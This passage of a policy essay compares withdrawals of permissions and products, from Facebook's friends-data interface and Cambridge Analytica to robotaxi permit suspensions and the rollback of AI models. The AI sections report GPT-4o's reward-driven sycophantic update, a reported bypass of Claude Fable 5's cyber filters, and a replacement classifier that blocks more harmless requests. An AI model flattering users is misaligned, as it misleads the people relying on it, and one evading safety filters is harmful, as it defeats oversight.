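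The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, settled earlier charges over the same practice in 2012. Its order forbade Facebook to mislead users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook added a warning to its privacy page that apps could receive information shared with friends, then removed the warning about four months after the order took effect but kept sharing the data.

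By August 2013 Facebook had decided internally to end the permission. An audit the next month found one app that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," an employee wrote. Money also affected who kept access. That year Facebook considered cutting off developers that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data.

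### A year's notice

On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect friends' data. Existing apps could continue for a year. According to the complaint, Facebook told developers about the extra year but did not tell its users.

Facebook switched off the old interface for most developers on 30 April 2015. The complaint alleges that it privately let more than two dozen keep their access, a few of them until June 2018. Fox Business' *Facebook reveals apps, others that got special access to user data* reports that Facebook told Congress it had given 61 developers about six more months to comply, including the dating app Hinge and the delivery company UPS. Another 52 makers of devices and software had separate access to user data so that they could build versions of Facebook for their products, and 14 of them still had it in 2018. Facebook admitted that it might have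 missed some extensions.

A notice period is fair to developers who have built a product on the old rule and need time to rebuild it. But anyone who wanted the data could also learn from Facebook's notice how long they had left to take it.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, had an app that predated Facebook's announcement and could still collect data on users' friends. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, this made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica, a company that profiled voters for political campaigns. The company was interested in research that predicted people's personalities from the public pages they had "liked" on Facebook. On 4 June 2014, five weeks after the announcement, Kogan's new company signed a contract with SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by the time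 of the opinion and did not contest the FTC's account.

That summer they paid Americans a few dollars each to answer a survey and connect their Facebook accounts. Half of the participants refused to connect at first, so they added a promise to the app that it would not download participants' names or anything else that identified them. The app collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' answers and likes, then used it to estimate the personalities of their friends, who had not taken the survey. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, and it collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends.

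Facebook missed a chance to stop the data collection. According to ICO (2020), from Britain's data protection regulator, Kogan applied on 6 May 2014 to keep his access beyond the one-year notice period. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it let the app keep its existing access. If Facebook had ended the permission for everyone on the day of the announcement, the app could not have collected friends' data that summer. A milder option was to keep existing apps running but cap the number of friends' records each could request. The 2013 audit had already identified apps that took far more data than they seemed to need.

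### Data that had already left

After journalists reported on the project in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had deleted it. SCL's certificate, which its director Alexander Nix signed, is dated April 2017, 16 months after the reports.

The ICO later used seized computers, emails and interviews to work out what had happened. SCL's staff had searched their servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts to remove more data from linked databases and backups, which suggests that the first attempt had missed a lot. Some staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. Investigators also found what appeared to be the data on other servers and in Gmail accounts. They found evidence that Kogan's company had shared some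 of it with the University of Toronto and a firm called Eunoia Technologies.

The FTC concluded that others still held the data or models based on it. A model keeps what it learned even after its owner deletes the training data, so the FTC's settlements with Kogan and Nix required them to destroy the algorithms as well as the data.

The number of people the app affected is uncertain. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, estimated up to 87 million worldwide, mostly in the United States. Facebook said this was a maximum and that it did not know exactly what the app had shared (TechRadar, *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*). About 300,000 people worldwide used the app, so each exposed up to 290 people on average. In Germany the app had only 65 users, but Facebook (2018) told parliamentary committees that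 309,815 other Germans might have been affected, presumably many of them through friends abroad. SCL eventually received data on a smaller group, about 30 million American voters.

Cambridge Analytica was a customer of only one app's developer. The Justice Department alleges that Facebook had no organised way of tracking the data it released, so it could not establish where most of it had gone or how recipients had used it. Fox Business reports that many of the developers that took unusually large amounts of data had gone out of business by 2018.

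Facebook could restrict access quickly when it chose to. In April 2018, after the scandal became worldwide news, Facebook (2018) told developers that apps using its events and groups data would lose access that day. Apps using data from public pages had 90 days to apply for a review. These changes limited future collection but did not affect copies that developers already held. Facebook could not recall those copies, just as an AI developer cannot recall copies of model weights.

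Nobody knows how much harm the lost data did. The ICO found that SCL had used mostly common, freely available software, that some SCL staff doubted the results, and that SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. The ICO could not determine whether Kogan's data had shaped any particular campaign. It concluded that the data could not have been used in Britain's EU referendum, because the data SCL received was about American voters.

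The cost to Facebook is easier to measure. It paid a £500,000 fine in Britain. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges of violating the FTC's 2012 order. According to the FTC, that was almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The $5 billion was not for the Cambridge Analytica affair alone, because the government's case also covered other conduct, such as targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for account security.

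### The Open Game License

Facebook never promised developers permanent access, but Wizards of the Coast, the Hasbro subsidiary that publishes the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, promised something close to it when it issued the Open Game License in 2000. The license let anyone publish and sell material based on the game's core rules without paying royalties. Hundreds of publishers came to rely on it, including Paizo, whose rival game Pathfinder grew out of the licensed rules.

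In early January 2023, a draft replacement for the Open Game License leaked. It would have ended the version in force, 1.0a, and the dispute over whether Wizards could do that depended on the words "perpetual" and "authorized". Version 1.0a granted perpetual rights but did not call them irrevocable. In law, "perpetual" may mean only that a licence has no end date, so the owner might still be able to withdraw it. The licence also let people use "any authorized version" of its text, and Wizards took this to mean that it could declare version 1.0a no longer authorised.

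Critics replied that the licence contained no procedure for de-authorising a version and ended only for users who broke its terms. Publishers had also given something in return by agreeing to share the rules they derived from Wizards' material on the same terms, so the licence looked more like a contract than a favour. Wizards had once said on its website that publishers could keep using an old version if they disliked a new one. The critics seem to have had the better argument, but no court decided the matter.

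The leaked text, by Wizards of the Coast (2023), would have barred anyone who rejected the new commercial terms from earning income from work based on the rules and created on or after 13 January 2023, unless they negotiated their own deal. The Conversation reports that the terms would have required publishers to register new products, and companies that earned more than $750,000 a year to pay royalties. The draft would also have let Wizards change the licence again later and required publishers to license their own content back to Wizards.

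According to the law firm CMS's *Dungeons, Dragons, and the Perils of Intellectual Property Licensing*, Wizards gave two reasons other than money: it wanted to stop people using its material for hateful purposes and to preserve its own freedom to operate. The first concern was reasonable, because version 1.0a gave Wizards little power over hateful content, but addressing it did not require royalties.

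Players and publishers reacted within days. Paizo announced a rival licence that no single company would control. Shea (2023) reports in *WOTC Attempts to Deauthorize the OGL 1.0a* that many thousands of people cancelled their accounts with D&D Beyond, Wizards' online service. Outsiders could not check the number, and Shea, who writes material for the game, opposed the plan.

Wizards retreated in stages. It first said that the leaked text was only a draft meant to encourage feedback, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2023), but the text's start date of 13 January fits poorly with that explanation. On 19 January Wizards offered version 1.2, without royalties or the licence-back, and promised to release the game's core mechanics under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that anyone can use (Gordon, 2023). D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL ‘Playtest’* described the new licence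 as "perpetual, irrevocable"; version 1.0a had not included the word "irrevocable". But version 1.2 would still have ended 1.0a, and most people who answered Wizards' survey about it objected to that. On 27 January, about three weeks after the leak, Wizards left version 1.0a in place and released the entire reference document for the core rules under Creative Commons.

Wizards cannot undo that release. It can stop distributing the document, but people keep their permission to use it unless they break the licence's terms, for example by failing to credit the source. Under *Stone v. Mississippi*, a legislature could not have bound its successors in this way. A company can make a more durable promise than a government can, because it has no public power to preserve when it gives up part of its own copyright.

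Irrevocability also makes mistakes permanent. The 403-page document included names that Wizards had previously kept off-limits, such as the vampire villain Strahd von Zarovich, according to Bell of Lost Souls' *D&D* (2023). If including them was an oversight, Wizards had no way to correct it. The attempt to withdraw the old permission left the company with less control over this material than before, and without the control over hateful uses that it had wanted.

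The promise covers only the document that Wizards released. Wizards could still choose other terms for later rules, although it used Creative Commons again for the revised edition's core rules in 2025. The Open Gaming Foundation (2023), which supports open game licences, judged the position "stable and safe" within two weeks of the retreat. In March Shea wrote that the damage to Wizards' reputation remained.

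### Reddit's charges and Unity's fee

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its programming interface, which outside apps had used for free to show and post messages. At the end of May it told developers the price would be $0.24 per 1,000 requests, and it began charging on 1 July. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year. He closed the app on 30 June, and several other apps closed too.

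More than 8,000 Reddit communities closed to the public in protest that June, most of them for two days. Reddit exempted some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities, but it kept the charges and pressed moderators to reopen. It soon began earning money from AI companies that wanted its text for training, including Google, which reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for access.

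On 12 September 2023 Unity, which makes software for building video games, announced that from January 2024 it would charge developers up to $0.20 each time someone installed a game that had passed certain revenue and download thresholds. The fee would have applied to games already on sale, although Unity had told developers in 2019 that they could keep the terms attached to the version they used. Many developers threatened to move to other software. Within two weeks Unity exempted existing games and capped the fee at 2.5 percent of revenue, and its chief executive left in October. A year after announcing the fee, Unity cancelled it and raised subscription prices instead. Unity never charged the fee, because it had not yet fully released the first version covered by the revised terms.

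The table applies the yardstick to all four cases. For Wizards and Unity, it describes the old terms that each company tried to withdraw.

| Measurement | Facebook friends' data | Open Game License | Reddit's free interface | Unity's terms without an install fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | About two and a half years, from 2007 to EPIC's complaint of December 2009 | No clear warning, since the reasons were partly commercial | No clear warning, for the same reason | None, since the reason was commercial |
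| Time to decision | Nearly four years to the internal decision, and eight more months to the announcement | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Time to removal | A year for most apps and about four years for a few | Never removed, since Wizards gave up after three weeks | About ten weeks from the announcement | Never removed, since Unity cancelled the fee after a year |
| What remained | Copies of the data and models built from it | The old licence and an irrevocable new one | Free access for some moderation tools and accessibility apps | Subscriptions, at higher prices |
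| Who paid | Users whose data spread, and Facebook | Wizards, and publishers who planned for the loss of the licence | App makers, their users and volunteer moderators | Unity, and developers who prepared to switch |

Reddit's opponents were numerous and well organised, but they lost, probably because they had nowhere comparable to go. A community that left would have had to abandon its old discussions and persuade its members to follow. Game developers could choose other software for their next project, and publishers could write for Pathfinder or adopt Paizo's licence. Wizards and Unity also threatened products that people had already made or were selling, while Reddit charged only for future requests. Short notice may have helped Reddit too, since its charges took effect a month after developers learned the price. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

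## Robotaxi permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can withdraw a driverless car permit almost as fast as a platform can change its rules. The DMV needs a safety reason, and the company can ask for a hearing, but it must stop operating the cars first. By contrast, the manufacturer of the drug Makena and the makers of pesticides facing cancellation could keep selling their products during their disputes with regulators.

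The DMV has used this power against two robotaxi companies, which carry passengers in cars without drivers. In October 2023 it suspended all driverless operations by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, from freeways but let it keep operating in cities.

### Permission in steps

The DMV decides whether robotaxis may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means serving the public. The CPUC has one set of rules for free pilot rides and another for paid rides, and it sets stricter requirements for companies whose cars have no safety driver.

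Few companies get to the last step, a deployment permit. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies allowed to test with a driver, six allowed to test without one, and only one or two, including Waymo, allowed to deploy.

A deployment permit applies only within the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which the company designed them to drive. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists these conditions by area and road type. To add an area, a company needs the DMV's approval and then the CPUC's approval of an updated passenger safety plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of these steps for Waymo.

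| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California | November 2025 | August 2026 |

This is a staged release, in which a company or regulator opens access in steps and decides at each step whether to go further. A company can also move more slowly than its permits allow. Waymo had permission to use California's freeways from 2024 but did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, according to Fox News.

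Each step also adds people who would lose something if the state reversed it. When Waymo applied for its latest expansion, the CPUC received 29 supportive responses, including from the National Federation of the Blind of California and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Only two bodies, both from San Diego, protested. The city's transit agency feared that stalled Waymos would block streets and trolley tracks, as they had in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and it wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff dismissed the protests because the commission had already settled those policy questions and because road safety was the DMV's job.

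Under the state's revised rules, local emergency officials can now temporarily close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars ignore such an order may face permit restrictions or a suspension.

### Cruise, 2023–2024

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

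On the evening of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. More than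 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody at the meeting pointed it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California. Two days later, it also stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country.

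In November, within about five weeks of the crash, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. The chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in a few cities with humans behind the wheel, but despite the software fix it never returned to driverless service.

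GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work on 10 December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. It expected to save over $1 billion a year. The suspension caused only part of the loss, since most of the roughly $2.7 billion Cruise lost in 2023 came before it. GM said it stopped because of growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand. But Cruise had spent more than a year without driverless customers while Waymo was adding cities, which must have made GM's decision easier.

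### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, within five months of the company's first public freeway rides. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

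Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. The company decided on 8 June to issue a recall and began updating the software eight days later. It started returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new version. Public rides may have come back more slowly, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) was still reporting their return in late July.

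*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had eight more incidents in closed lanes after the fix, between 1 October and 6 November, and then three on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

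On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. It called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", chiefly because of the danger to construction workers. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV also cited the restrictions and corrective action that had followed the May incidents. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides across the United States the same day. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

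The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults. The DMV gave no date or numerical test, so its officials will have to judge how much evidence is enough. In other states, Waymo can decide when to return to freeways. As of 30 November it was still working on a fix. Its latest recall, which covers all 4,488 of its cars, keeps them off freeways in the meantime.

Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that city service continued at more than half a million rides a week.

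### Why one company lost everything and the other lost only freeways

Freeways are easy to separate from the rest of a robotaxi service. The cars' maps distinguish them from other roads, and most trips can take another route, though more slowly. Waymo also offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV could therefore remove the dangerous use without deciding whether the whole service was safe. Because Waymo kept most of its business, it had less reason to fight the decision.

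The DMV could not have contained Cruise's fault with a similar restriction. A car can trap a pedestrian on any street, and the DMV needed honest crash reports from everywhere Cruise drove. It could have cut the fleet again, as it had in August, but a smaller fleet would have had the same software and the same managers. Waymo's second November recall also involved a fault that could occur on any road. Its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed them by hand, but Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the recall.

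A drawback of partial withdrawal is that a company that keeps most of its income can afford to try again soon. Waymo returned to freeways about five weeks after the May incidents, and construction workers bore the risk of that second attempt. But Cruise's experience suggests that a full suspension can last long enough to end a service even after engineers have fixed the original fault.

Both companies controlled their own fleets, so they left almost no product in other people's hands. By contrast, Vioxx remained in people's homes after its withdrawal, and farmers still had dicamba in their sheds. Waymo owns every car, so it had no customers or dealers to notify of the June recall, and it updated the whole driverless fleet in 13 days. It can confine the cars to city streets with a similar update, much as the provider of a hosted chat model can switch the model off.

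Central control also has a drawback, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes on a single day in May. Seven human drivers could do that too, but retraining one would not help the others. A software update changes every car, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one.

### What it costs to stop

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, stopping them also causes harm. The most favourable comparison comes from Waymo itself, which says its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million miles, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

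The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied widely by city, at 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The institute's result makes Waymo's claim more credible, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

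Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. Assuming an average ride of five miles, half a million rides a week come to 2.5 million miles, and human drivers would have about eight more injury crashes a week over that distance. Stopping city service would probably add fewer crashes than that, since some passengers would take a bus or stay at home.

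The freeway ban gives up much less safety benefit, because human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, which leaves less for a robotaxi to improve on. Waymo's safety record also comes mostly from city streets, because the public could not ride on freeways until November 2025 and the company stopped those rides for weeks in 2026. A good average record does not show that the cars are safe around road workers. The DMV withdrew permission for freeways, where the evidence of safety was weakest, and left it in place for city streets.

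| Measurement | Cruise | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | About 14 months, from permission for paid driverless rides in June 2022 to the fire engine crash | About 5 months, from the first public rides to the Phoenix incidents |
| Time to decision | About 2 months, or 22 days from the October crash | 7 months to the state's bar, though Waymo restricted freeway driving itself in April and May |
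| Time to removal | Immediate in California, 2 days elsewhere | The same day, in California and elsewhere |
| What remained | Testing with safety drivers | City service, and freeway tests with staff behind the wheel |
| Who paid | The injured woman, Cruise's staff and GM | Waymo, and passengers with slower trips |

Cruise's warning date is debatable because city officials had complained about stalled cars before the fire engine crash. Waymo's seven months include a repair that seemed to work for about three months, so the DMV did not simply wait. Removal was almost immediate in both cases, so only a quicker decision could have led to earlier action.

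## Hosted AI models that were withdrawn, restored or removed

The company that hosts an AI model controls it even more tightly than Waymo controls its cars, because users never hold any part of the product. The company can replace the model for everyone in about a day, or switch it off in an evening. Since 2025, OpenAI has voluntarily withdrawn versions of ChatGPT's model, the US government has forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and the Pentagon has set out to remove Anthropic's models from military systems.

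### A flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o became the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI later changed its behaviour several times by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

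Part of the cause was a change in how OpenAI scored answers during training. Training uses several reward signals to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

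OpenAI tested the update before launch but missed its sycophancy, which none of the tests measured. The model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The live comparison was unlikely to expose sycophancy, since people who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly.

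OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting about five days could still have reached many of them. It is not known how many acted on bad advice.

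The rollback caused users almost no disruption, because OpenAI had kept the old version and nobody had had time to depend on the new one. The company promised to test future updates for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users with almost no notice. During the launch presentation, it had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Thousands of users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon gave the model back to paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's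 warmth.

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. This partly reversed the restoration. Users could still select GPT-4o, but it no longer handled some of the conversations for which its defenders valued it most.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Based on ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025, 0.1 percent would have been about 500,000 people. Only paying subscribers had regained access to GPT-4o, so its share among people who could choose it was presumably higher.

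The six months between the two removals worked like an unplanned notice period. Most users moved to newer models in that time, and OpenAI improved those models in response to the complaints. Facebook's year of notice to app developers let Kogan collect more data before the deadline. OpenAI's delay did not carry that risk, because subscribers could not download the model.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but not the later version that ChatGPT's users knew. The newest fixed version there dated from November 2024, Wu reports, and on 17 February OpenAI removed the rolling version, which had followed the one in ChatGPT. Some users tried to build their own imitations before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

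### What users lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that carried the #keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 percent of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment, and some of these users wrote that they were grieving a friend. About 6 percent of posts contained both.

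Lai also found that 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice talked about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts, but the first group was not clearly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", about half talked about rights. Lai treats this as a sign that the way OpenAI removed the model turned private disappointment into an organised protest. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it, because people who were already angry may have used both kinds of language.

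The posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's much larger study of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 found a similar mixture of attachment, practical reliance and doubts about the replacement. Both studies collected posts under a hashtag that called for GPT-4o's return, so they describe the protesters well but do not show how common such feelings were among all ChatGPT users.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the complaints. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction rather than a considered judgement that the new model was worse. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can lead users to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem. That reading fits many of the posts, but it does not account for people who had built working routines around GPT-4o and suffered a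 practical loss, whatever they felt about the model.

The sycophancy episode gives another reason for caution. Users liked the flattering update in the live comparison, so their missing a warm and agreeable model is poor evidence about whether it was good for them, though better evidence of the harm its removal will cause. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), another early study of the protest, argues that a model's behaviour should be controlled before attachment spreads. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma in which users' feelings, rather than factories and roads, make a technology hard to change.

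### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) described the Trump administration as running a "de facto" licensing system for advanced AI models. The system originated mostly in a few days that June. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before major releases and expressly did not create a licence requirement. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small number of approved organisations, for defending computer systems.

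Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that the company's researchers had found a way round Fable's filters. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration had asked Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Officials spent the next day pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When that failed, they turned to export controls.

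Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

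Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, they were unavailable worldwide by midnight. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

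The legal basis was new and open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But people who use a hosted model never receive a copy of it, and Commerce had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The essay in Harvard Law Review also notes that the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered nearly every foreign national.

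Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against the company. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill that January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access. A Commerce official later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

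Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including some from its competitors, and they found the same flaws. Those tests are the strongest evidence on either side, but Anthropic ran them and had an interest in the result.

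### The terms of return

On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order's licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in return. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce cited Anthropic's commitments when it lifted the controls, and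 reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company fails to meet those commitments. Fable 5's return was therefore a little like an accelerated drug approval, which the regulator can withdraw if the company doesn't meet the conditions.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Similarly, when GPT-4o returned to ChatGPT in August 2025, OpenAI began moving some users' conversations to other models. In both cases, the company brought the model back under its old name before it had restored the old service.

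Public evidence of customers' losses comes largely from one lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

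Fable 5 had been available for three days when it was withdrawn, so either Legion had rebuilt its product around the model very quickly or the complaint overstates the harm. Most customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. Anthropic said that the order recalled a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but so soon after launch that figure must mostly describe people who could have used Fable 5, not people who relied on it. If the government had acted six months later, the losses would probably have been far larger.

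### Checks before release

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for the limit. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events, together with a "voluntary framework" that officials reportedly finished in August and kept secret, amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Conner also wrote this piece, so it is not independent support for his Lawfare article. The think tank also opposes the administration on many issues.

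The description seems fair about the effects. OpenAI waited for approval in a month when the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. But two releases are a small sample, and because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell which models need approval or what developers must show to get it.

Checking a model before release has one clear advantage, because if officials hold it back, customers lose only something they had hoped to use, as would-be online bettors did in Nebraska.

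### The Pentagon and Claude

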